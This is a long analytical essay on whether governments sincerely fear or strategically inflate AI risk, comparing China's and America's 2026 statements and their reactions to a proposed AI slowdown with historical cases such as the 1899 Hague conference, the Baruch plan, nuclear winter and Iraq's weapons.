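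At home, a government can use alarm to get things that people would normally refuse to give it. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes this process and calls it securitization.

Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation or its way of life. The speaker then asks an audience to accept measures outside the normal rules, perhaps secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the issue is then no longer handled through ordinary politics.

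The theory is designed to apply whether or not the threat is real. Churchill in 1940 and the American leaders who exaggerated Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion could both have followed these steps. Showing that a government has securitized AI therefore doesn't show that it is feigning concern. A more useful test is whether the powers it wants would help address the danger it describes. For example, a government that warned of runaway AI and then asked for power over newspapers would deserve suspicion.

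### Chen Yixin's six risks

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. His ministry runs both foreign espionage and much of the Party's political policing. The essay, translated into English by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, opens conventionally, describing AI as an arena of rivalry between major powers and devoting several pages to Xi's guidance. Chen then turns to the dangers of AI.

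According to Lee, Chen named six kinds of risk, starting with political security. Hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and deepen social divisions. A convincing fake about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes Chen as calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

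The essay fits the theory closely. Chen has authority, and he describes a threat to the survival of the Party's rule. He asks for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, more security reviews, new laws, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. China Leadership Monitor notes that "political security" was already a prominent part of his ministry's work, so he was asking to expand what it already did.

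Chen's main audience was probably other officials. Chinese leaders don't need voters' permission, and the public has little chance to object. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to control rather than consent. Lee describes a division, with many exceptions, between agencies that want control over AI (including Chen's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration) and those that want AI to spread quickly (including the state planning commission and the industry ministry). Arguing that AI threatens the regime helps the first group win money and authority from the second.

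This gives Chen a motive to exaggerate the threat, but little reason to invent it. Fake videos exist, and a security service in a one-party state would worry about them even if its budget were fixed. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, also judges that the Party worries mostly that AI could weaken its political control. If so, Chen's proposals are sensible responses to that worry, and a minister who sincerely shared it would have written much the same essay.

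It is much weaker evidence of a fear of uncontrollable AI. The dangers China Daily lists come from hostile people, foreign spies, some countries' restrictions on access to technology, outdated laws and changes in warfare, not from AI that acts against everyone's wishes. Lee finds Xi's calls for human control ambiguous too, and asks whose control he means.

A minister who actually feared loss of control would have asked for different measures, perhaps compulsory tests of what models can do on their own or limits on the decisions officials may hand over to them. He would also have had doubts about China's "AI+" programme, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Targets like these encourage passive loss of control. Chen proposed no slowdown. Lee explains that Chen sees security as what allows development to continue.

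The essay also suggests that China has acted slowly. In April 2025, after a study session on AI, the Party's top leaders called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Seventeen months later, Chen was still calling for the swift creation of something similar. Disputes between agencies could explain the delay, but frightened governments can usually settle such disputes faster.

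The Cyberspace Administration's latest governance framework, from September 2026, does recognise the risk of losing control of AI. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 went further, though jacquesthibs notes that it didn't call for slowing down. Some officials in Beijing are probably worried about runaway AI, but the most powerful agencies probably have other concerns.

### What worried voters reward

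Elected leaders have a more direct reason to sound alarmed, because warning about AI puts them in agreement with a majority of the public. In October 2026, AP-NORC published a poll of Americans titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

A leader can sometimes win more votes by siding with a minority, because people who hold an opinion may not vote on it. Suppose 60% of voters want AI to slow down, but only one in twenty of them would switch parties over it. A leader who sounded the alarm would gain 3 points. Suppose also that 25% want faster growth from AI, and one in five of them would switch, perhaps because their jobs or savings depend on it. A leader who promised growth and dismissed the danger would gain 5 points, so a cynical leader would do that even though most voters want AI to slow down.

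A serious accident could reverse this. If it doubled, to one in ten, the share of worried voters who would switch, alarm would be worth 6 points. The same leader would then start giving warnings without having changed any belief about AI. But an accident is also a good reason for an honest leader to worry more, so a rise in official concern after one is hard to interpret.

The numbers are invented, but real leaders have made different choices. Burnham moved from promising growth to warning about control within five months. Trump rejected a slowdown a few weeks before the midterm elections, even though most American adults thought AI was moving too fast. If he had followed the polls alone, he would have sounded worried. Either he believed the danger was exaggerated, or he expected growth, investors and the contest with China to matter more to his supporters.

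When voters are frightened, a leader's warning therefore reveals little about what the leader believes, because it could be an attempt to please them. Leaders are easier to believe when they ask frightened voters for something those voters dislike, such as higher taxes to pay for inspections or slower growth in their pensions. They are also easier to believe when they warn about AI while nobody else is worried.

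Democracies can also treat AI as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. President Biden's 2023 order on sharing safety test results relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents unusual powers over industry for national defence. The concern looks fairly sincere because the powers matched the stated danger. The government asked for information about the systems it said it feared and gained no control over what people could say or read.

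The measure was also small and easy to undo. A president who deeply feared losing control of AI would have pressed Congress for a law that the next president could not cancel in a day. A divided Congress might have refused Biden, but even a failed attempt would have taken time and political favours that an unworried president would have used for something else.

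## Have governments feigned or inflated fear of a technology before?

Outsiders can't yet read what Trump's or Xi's advisers tell them in private about AI. For older technologies, historians have had decades to compare governments' public statements with their cables, letters and memoirs. Four cases roughly match the four motives: a country that was behind and asked for a freeze, a country that was ahead and offered to share control, a superpower that courted foreign opinion, and a president who wanted support at home for a war.

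### The Tsar's appeal of 1898

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Muravyov, handed foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a note from Tsar Nicholas II. In the note, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, Nicholas complained of the "intolerable burdens" that modern armaments imposed on all nations. He had been reading Ivan Bloch, a Polish financier who had written six volumes on the future of war. Bloch expected the next war to be long and to end in bankruptcy and social collapse, with no real winner (Hucker, 2015, *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*). Over a million people signed a petition supporting the Tsar.

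Other governments suspected a trick. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought that Russia couldn't afford to keep up, and said he would keep his dagger at his side during the "conference comedy". The British War Office worried about a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy until a coalition could challenge it. It also argued, in a way that suited the country with the world's largest navy, that better weapons made wars shorter and more humane, citing 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 so far in the nineteenth.

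The Kaiser was largely right about the money. Austria-Hungary was buying quick-firing field guns, and *Rosja a sprawa ograniczenia zbrojeń na konferencji haskiej w 1907 r* (Brzeziński, 1981) puts the cost of matching them at 120 million roubles. Russia's war minister, General Kuropatkin, suggested a pact in which neither country would buy the new guns.

Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) retells a newspaper story in which Sergei Witte, the finance minister, then objected that Austria would refuse and that the offer would reveal the poor state of Russia's finances. He suggested asking all the powers to economise instead, and Muravyov took the idea to the Tsar. The story flatters Witte and may have come from his friends. Brzeziński writes instead that the pact was dropped because it would have left Russia's army behind those of other countries.

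The French military attaché also reported that the chief of Russia's general staff saw an advantage in disarmament, because spending less on troops would let Russia build more strategic railways and become better at attacking.

So the Tsar's ministers wanted a freeze for reasons that had little to do with the horrors of war. The Tsar may well have been sincere, since Bloch's argument evidently impressed him. The note described a real burden of armaments and was open about the concern over cost, but it left out how much Russia in particular needed relief.

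At the conference that opened in The Hague in May 1899, Russia proposed that countries stop increasing their armies and military budgets for five years and their naval budgets for three. This was close to a complete halt, which suits a government that expects to fall further behind. Germany led the opposition, and the delegates agreed only that governments should study the question. According to the Russian historian Leonid Istyagin, the Russian government had by then made its propaganda gains, so it dropped its own proposal and turned to the laws of war.

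Russia's later conduct is more revealing. In April 1906 it circulated a programme for a second conference that firmly excluded limits on armaments. By then it had lost most of its modern warships in a war with Japan, and its navy had fallen from third to seventh in the world. A freeze would have kept it in seventh place. Alexander Izvolsky, who became foreign minister that May, said that disarmament interested only "hysterical women", professors of international law, and a few hypocrites and utopians. In July 1907 the Tsar approved a naval programme costing 126.7 million roubles, slightly more than the artillery bill that had prompted the first conference.

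Britain moved in the opposite direction. In 1899 it had refused to consider reducing its forces, but in July 1906, a few months after launching the battleship *Dreadnought*, it asked for arms limits to be put on the agenda. Germany had just decided to build similar ships, and a limit would have helped Britain stay ahead.

Both reversals have other possible explanations. Brzeziński notes that Nicholas was discouraged by his failure in 1899 and that his diplomats didn't want to annoy Germany. Some members of Britain's new Liberal government wanted to spend the money on social programmes. Still, each country favoured limits when they would have protected its position and opposed them when they would have harmed it. Observers could not have detected this pattern from a single appeal for restraint, only by seeing whether each country's principles changed when its military position did.

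A self-interested appeal can still do some good. The 1899 conference did nothing to stop the arms race, but it established a court of arbitration and rules of war. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, credit Russian diplomacy with a special role in creating modern international law.

### Two plans for the atomic bomb

On June 14, 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". His speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks.

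Baruch's plan revised an earlier one by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his main changes were that he added swift punishment for violators, barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it, and insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first.

Both plans would have ended with no country owning atomic bombs, but they differed greatly in what each side would give up in the process.

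| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | Ban atomic bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the control system is fully working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | The international community | Each country, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Remains |
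| If the agreement collapses early | The United States keeps its bombs and has learned Soviet secrets | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union has revealed little |

The order of the steps mattered because each government thought the agreement might collapse and wanted the other to bear the risk.

Each also accused the other of acting in bad faith. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device to preserve the American monopoly. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. He thought it was meant to seize moral leadership and distract from inspection. He suggested that Washington reply by offering to discuss all weapons, with unhampered inspection, which would expose Moscow's "pretensions" if it refused. But he added that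 the United States should make the offer only if it could do so sincerely.

Soviet records support much of Smith's suspicion. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Molotov and Stalin. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the government's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the lack of verification. He proposed adding international control and inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days.

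The change made the Soviet proposal more persuasive, but work on the bomb continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet government probably feigned its willingness to go without atomic weapons, but not necessarily its fear of them, since it had good reason to fear American ones.

Historians disagree more about the Americans. The preface to a 1972 congressional study, *The Baruch Plan*, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the experts behind the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan believed it could work. But they report that historians now consider Baruch weakly committed to international control, if at all. One view is that he designed his plan as propaganda. President Truman was attracted to international control at first but had lost interest by mid-1946.

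The veto clause is hard to interpret. Baruch argued, reasonably, that a country which seized an atomic plant might be able to make a bomb within a year, leaving no time for debate. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that removing the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war. A clause that achieved little and was almost certain to annoy Moscow would have been useful to someone who wanted a refusal. Critics made a similar complaint about the 1981 American "zero option" for missiles in Europe.

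Some American officials also thought they could do without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Anyone who accepted Groves's estimate had much less reason to make concessions, even if they sincerely feared an atomic arms race.

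In December 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the plan no longer had a realistic chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

It helps to ask what each side would have if such a proposal collapsed halfway. The answer can't prove insincerity, because a government that feared cheating would also want inspections before it disarmed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as unwilling to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union couldn't build its own. An effort to protect the rival from a collapse too is a better sign of good faith. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants among several countries, so that no side would have a great advantage if the system broke down. Baruch kept that idea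 but put the Soviet survey ahead of any American sacrifice.

The AI equivalent of Baruch's survey would be an agreement requiring China to open its data centres to inspectors before American companies slowed down. Beijing would probably see this as espionage, even if Washington feared uncontrollable AI and wanted only to prevent cheating.

### Nuclear winter and borrowed science

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that nuclear explosions would start enormous fires, whose smoke could block sunlight. A group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated that a large nuclear war could cool continental interiors to well below freezing for months. They published their findings in *Science* in December 1983 and called the effect "nuclear winter".

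Soviet scientists presented two climate models of their own that year, with similar results. Sagan thanked them for arranging "independent confirmation".

By contrast, Leon Gouré (1985) concluded in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, that Moscow saw the idea of nuclear winter mainly as an opportunity for propaganda. It could encourage peace movements in the West, increase opposition to American defence programmes and win support for Soviet arms-control proposals.

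Gouré's best evidence was that the Soviet scientists had taken the worst-case war scenarios and the figures for soot, on which the results mostly depended, from Western studies. One of the two models even relied on an obsolete Western simulation of the atmosphere. When Sagan asked for war scenarios that Soviet scientists considered likely, he got no answer. No one published criticism of the hypothesis in the Soviet Union, although American scientists argued about it openly.

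This matters because two studies are much more convincing than one only if they are independent. Suppose each of two teams has a 20% chance of wrongly predicting a nuclear winter. The chance that both make this mistake is 4% if they work independently, but close to 20% if the second team copies all the important assumptions of the first.

The Shanghai AI Lab used British testing software and reported AI risks similar to those found by Anthropic. Its results are better confirmation than the Soviet climate models were, because testing how a model behaves produces new data even when the software is borrowed. However, a flaw shared by the tests could still mislead both laboratories.

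Gouré was less sure what Soviet leaders believed, writing that their actual views remained "difficult to determine" and that he couldn't rule out a secret research programme. He had no access to Soviet archives, and worked from published sources and conversations with some of the scientists. He used similar material for a sequel, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-86*.

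He did find that Soviet weapons programmes and civil defence continued as before. This is only weak evidence against real alarm, because American weapons programmes didn't stop either, and a government that feared nuclear winter might still want missiles to deter an attack.

An earlier episode shows that alarm could be costly for a Soviet leader. In March 1954 Prime Minister Georgi Malenkov said that nuclear war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. Nikita Khrushchev and his allies opposed this view, and by late April Malenkov was saying that a war would ruin only capitalism. After his fall in 1955, the Party's journal attacked his original statement. Malenkov's warning is better evidence of belief than the talk of nuclear winter in 1983, which pleased the leadership. (He was also competing for power, so even he may have had another motive.)

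Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that the nuclear winter models had strongly encouraged him to seek disarmament. He had reason to present his decisions in a flattering light, but if he was telling the truth, at least one Soviet leader shared the fear that Moscow was exploiting.

A stronger accusation appeared in 2008 from Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected to the United States. He told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe.

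The KGB plausibly helped spread the idea, which would fit Gouré's findings. The claim that it invented the idea is much weaker. Tretyakov was repeating what he had learned from others, not describing his own operation, and no documents have emerged to confirm the story. The American researchers came to the subject through work on dust from volcanoes, asteroid impacts and storms on Mars. Gouré, who was very suspicious of Moscow, found that Soviet scientists had copied Western ones. If the KGB had created the hypothesis, we would expect Western scientists to have copied Soviet ones.

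American officials did not dismiss nuclear winter as mere propaganda either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the agency that paid for Gouré's report also received a warning that existing plans to evacuate cities might not improve people's long-term chances of survival. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, but a 2007 study using a modern climate model again found severe cooling. Georgiy Stenchikov, who had helped build one of the Soviet models that Gouré criticised, co-wrote the study.

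A government can therefore damage the credibility of sound science by using it as propaganda. Soviet officials exaggerated their scientists' contribution, which gave sceptics a reason to distrust a hypothesis that was plausible without any Soviet support.

### Iraq and the case for war

In August 2002 the US vice president, Dick Cheney, said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Two weeks later the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, warned against waiting for a mushroom cloud as proof. Congress authorised the use of force in October, and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003.

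Critics suspected that the weapons were a pretext and that the administration really wanted to control oil, reshape the Middle East or finish the 1991 war against Iraq. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, seemed to support them in May 2003, when he said officials had settled on the weapons as their central argument because everyone could agree on it. But officials can believe an argument and also choose it because it is the most persuasive one they have.

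After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The American government had been wrong about the main danger, but later inquiries found that most officials had believed it was real.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements, but found no evidence that politicians had pressed them to change their conclusions. Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that British officials had an ingrained belief that Iraq still had such weapons.

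The decision to invade Iraq is evidence that officials believed the weapons existed. Officials who knew otherwise would also have known that an occupation was likely to expose their deception within months. Some might have taken that risk, or hoped that a quick victory would make voters forget about the weapons. But the administration vaccinated many of its troops against smallpox and sent them in with protective suits, which makes much more sense if it expected to find the weapons it had described.

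Officials inflated the threat by overstating the evidence for it. In September 2002, Rice said that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were really suited only to a nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence office doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared officials' public statements about Iraq with the intelligence they had received. The intelligence generally supported what they said about chemical and biological weapons, but not their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners or that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists such weapons.

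The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked in 2004 why open debate had failed to correct these exaggerations. Many scholars had expected a free press, independent experts and an opposition party to expose weak arguments for war. Kaufmann thought that several things had prevented this:

- The administration could shift the debate towards the questions that favoured it. By arguing about whether Saddam was dangerous, it drew attention away from whether existing measures were already containing him.
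- It controlled secret intelligence and could release the parts that helped its case.
- The public tends to defer to presidents on foreign policy, which made Bush's claims more credible than those of his critics.
- The press, outside experts and the Democrats were too weak or too cautious to offer much resistance.
- The attacks of September 11, 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

Securitization theory requires an audience's agreement, and Kaufmann's account of the Iraq case adds that the audience, though free to object, depended on the speaker for much of its information. A similar dependence could arise with AI if governments tested the most capable models in secret. AI companies would be harder to mislead than most members of Congress were in 2002, because the companies know their own models and employ many of the experts.

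Kaufmann also proposed a way to recognize threat inflation without knowing what officials privately believe. One sign is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts consider plausible. Another is a pattern of worst-case judgements on unrelated questions, since an honest analyst would expect some of them to turn out better than feared. Officials may also hold alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence, or use circular reasoning, as the Bush administration did when it cited Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostile intentions.

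A government might make the same circular argument about AI, claiming that a rival's secrecy proves it is building something dangerous and that the danger explains the secrecy.

Sincere belief probably made the exaggeration easier. An official who was sure the weapons existed could overstate doubtful evidence and expect to be proved right on the larger point. Someone convinced that AI will escape human control might similarly overstate the significance of an ambiguous laboratory accident without feeling dishonest. Officials' sincere belief in a danger is therefore not a reason to accept every example they give of it.

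### Invented fears and useful ones

None of the four cases fits the simplest accusation, that a government made up a danger in which none of its leaders believed.

| Case | Did the government believe in the danger? | What did it exaggerate or hide? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898 | The Tsar probably did; his ministers cared more about cost | Russia's particular need for a freeze |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1946 | Yes, in both countries | How willing it was to live without the bomb |
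| Soviet Union, 1983 | Uncertain | The independence of its scientists' work |
| United States, 2002–03 | Mostly yes | The strength of the nuclear evidence and the link with al-Qaeda |

In at least three of the cases, a government made use of a sincere belief. The Soviet campaign on nuclear winter comes closest to feigned concern, because nobody has shown what Soviet leaders thought in 1983, but the hypothesis came from honest scientists.

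Four chosen cases can show what is possible but not how often it happens. Even a random sample of four would be too small to show that. If a quarter of all government alarms were pure inventions, a random sample of four would contain none about 32% of the time. If half were inventions, the sample would contain none about 6% of the time.

These cases are also famous, which biases the sample in ways that are hard to measure. A list like this would miss any government that invented a danger and was never caught, or that gave an honest warning nobody questioned.

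The comparison with AI is also limited because officials in every case feared what people would do with weapons, or what those weapons would do to the climate once used. None warned that the technology might act on its own. The cases are therefore closer to American warnings about Chinese military AI than to either country's warnings about loss of control. Everyone also knew in 1946 that the bomb worked, whereas it is less clear that AI could escape human control.

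## Do the reactions to the slowdown proposal of September 2026 fit these motives?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments had to react within days to a proposal to slow AI down before it escaped human control. The proposal came from companies, so the episode is better evidence of how governments interpret alarm than of how they profess it. It still tests the four motives, because a government that wants others to fear AI should welcome it when someone else spreads that fear.

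### Two weeks in September

The two governments had agreed in May to restart official talks on AI. Sheehan and Zhuang write that in June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Some mainstream Chinese outlets covered these statements, but Beijing did not respond officially.

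In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei argued that America could slow down only as far as allowed by its companies' lead over rivals, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". He therefore also asked that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

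The reactions came quickly:

- On September 13 the Global Times published its "Cold War playbook" editorial, which described the essay as "packed with containment provisions", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).
- The same day Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that won't happen, in remarks that Chen takes from Reuters.
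- On September 14 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI.
- Also on September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports.
- On September 24, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China's commerce ministry announced that trade negotiators had just held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

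Trump also called the danger a hoax and alleged a "SICK conspiracy". Altman had tried flattery, telling *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but neither leader took up the idea of a slowdown.

### Opposite suspicions

Beijing and Trump distrusted the proposal for opposite reasons. Chinese editorials treated it as a plan to hold China back, while Trump said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

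The editorials in the Global Times and China Daily, as Sheehan and Zhuang summarise them, described a plot in which America would first hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use its lead to build a global safety regime without China. The newspapers also accused American companies of using China as an excuse for enormous spending and for regulations that would keep out domestic competitors.

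Other Chinese critics focused on the companies' commercial position. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, said a company that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, who studies trade, thought talk of runaway AI gave the companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

Each suspicion fits part of the proposal. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while one combined with denying China chips could widen the American lead.

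The charge of concealment is weaker. The Global Times wrote of "ulterior motives", but Amodei stated the chip demands openly and explained why he thought a slowdown required them. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. This reasoning may be self-serving, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but he gave it publicly.

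Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but the plan would also deny China chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei might answer that the controls are insurance in case China refuses, but they also make a refusal more likely.

Official Chinese criticism mostly avoided discussing the pace of AI development. Sheehan and Zhuang expected this, because the Communist Party will always respond to an attack on it when a text combines that attack with a policy proposal. They also found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts, which they distinguish from rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Both doubts could weaken if someone else made the proposal, or if it included a way to check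 who was complying.

So Guo's reply is a poor guide to what Beijing would accept. Guo was answering a reporter's question about one American executive's essay, and used the answer to ask for cooperation as well as to complain.

### One agreement, two accounts

Xi's visit ended on September 25 with the agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments described the agreement in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side.

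| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name for the dialogue sounds more alarming than it is, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. A foreign official who took it literally might think the White House had begun to fear machines far cleverer than people, much as an English reader can misunderstand *anquan*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text didn't use it, and neither did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI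 dialogue* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel in the talks before the summit, so at least one senior American official thought AI incidents serious enough to need a direct line to Beijing. But Berkowitz notes that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using it. If the channel is meant for cyberattacks by people using AI, a government could want it without believing that AI might escape control.

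*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi told his hosts AI must develop under human control. Less than two weeks earlier, his foreign ministry had condemned American fear-mongering. The two statements are compatible if Beijing objected to who was spreading the fear, and to what they wanted done about it, more than to the fear itself. China's minister of state security also published warnings about AI in the same month.

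### From Washington to Shenzhen

On September 28 Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) has the full statement). A few days later Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had warned that safety talks could become another form of containment, was noticeably more hopeful. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks would cover, it cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and listed three subjects:

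- The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.
- They would place AI within wider exchanges, so that China took a full part and more countries had a voice.

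The second item is surprisingly strict, with deadlines and consequences for silence. A sincere government would want both, because a late warning about an escaped model is of little use, whereas a government that wanted only to look responsible could have proposed an exchange of views without them.

But a laggard looking for information would also want incident reports. The leader has the most capable models, so its accidents are probably the most revealing. If American laboratories had four serious incidents for every one in China, a reporting rule that covered both countries equally would give Beijing four reports for every one Washington received. The rule would also embarrass a government that hid its accidents, so Beijing would take some risk by proposing it.

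Bessent described a similar agenda in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later the administration tightened its chip controls.

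Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and their governments again gave different accounts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but the Xinhua account doesn't mention military decisions.

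Trump's own position had become harder to describe. At the summit he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). jacquesthibs quotes him saying the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a president can dislike global rules and still make a deal with one country. But joint guardrails seem to conflict with his view in September that a clever president was the only guardrail America needed.

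It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. On November 24, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, still listed the next dialogue for that month. This suggests that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen hadn't counted as the exchange. Abiri wanted the talks to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the subject Bessent had mentioned. A delay of a few weeks to the exchange would be weak evidence of anything, since the two leaders also planned to meet in Miami in mid-December.

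### What each motive predicted

A government that trails in AI and hopes for delay should have welcomed at least the proposed slowdown. A leading government that uses fear of runaway AI to justify export controls should have welcomed the whole essay, which offered a respected expert's argument for those controls. The table compares these expectations, and those for the other two motives, with what the governments did.

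| Motive | Expected reaction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, for a laggard | China encourages the slowdown | China said nothing official about the summer's calls, then condemned the essay |
| Justifying controls, for a leader | The White House endorses the warning | Trump called it a hoax; the White House later tightened controls for other stated reasons |
| Standing abroad | A government sounds responsible and promotes a forum where it has influence | China called for cooperation, human control and a central role for the UN; Trump opposed global rules |
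| Support at home | An elected leader echoes worried voters before an election | Trump dismissed the warnings before the midterms and spoke of guardrails afterwards |

Of these motives, gaining standing abroad best fits China's behaviour. Beijing criticised an American plan, presented itself as the reasonable party and asked for a larger role for an institution in which it has a veto. But a Chinese government that sincerely feared AI and distrusted Washington would probably have done the same. The motive also doesn't explain why Altman's suggestion of a Nobel Prize tempted neither leader, although both agreed to something more modest within two weeks.

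The domestic motive fits Trump's reactions poorly, because he was most dismissive before the midterms. He talked about guardrails later, the day after he met Xi, so a wish to show a result from the summit explains the timing better than a wish for votes.

The White House doesn't appear to have used concern about runaway AI to justify controls. Two months after the essay, the administration restricted remote access to data centres, as Amodei had asked, but still hadn't endorsed the slowdown. Pressure from Congress could explain the rule without the essay. But the essay had given the administration a ready-made argument based on runaway AI, and the administration didn't use it in its official case for the rule.

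This sequence also gives Chinese officials some reason to think they read the essay correctly. They had said that the controls were its real proposal and the slowdown was for show. They may have been wrong about what Amodei wanted, but they were roughly right that Washington would adopt the controls and not the slowdown.
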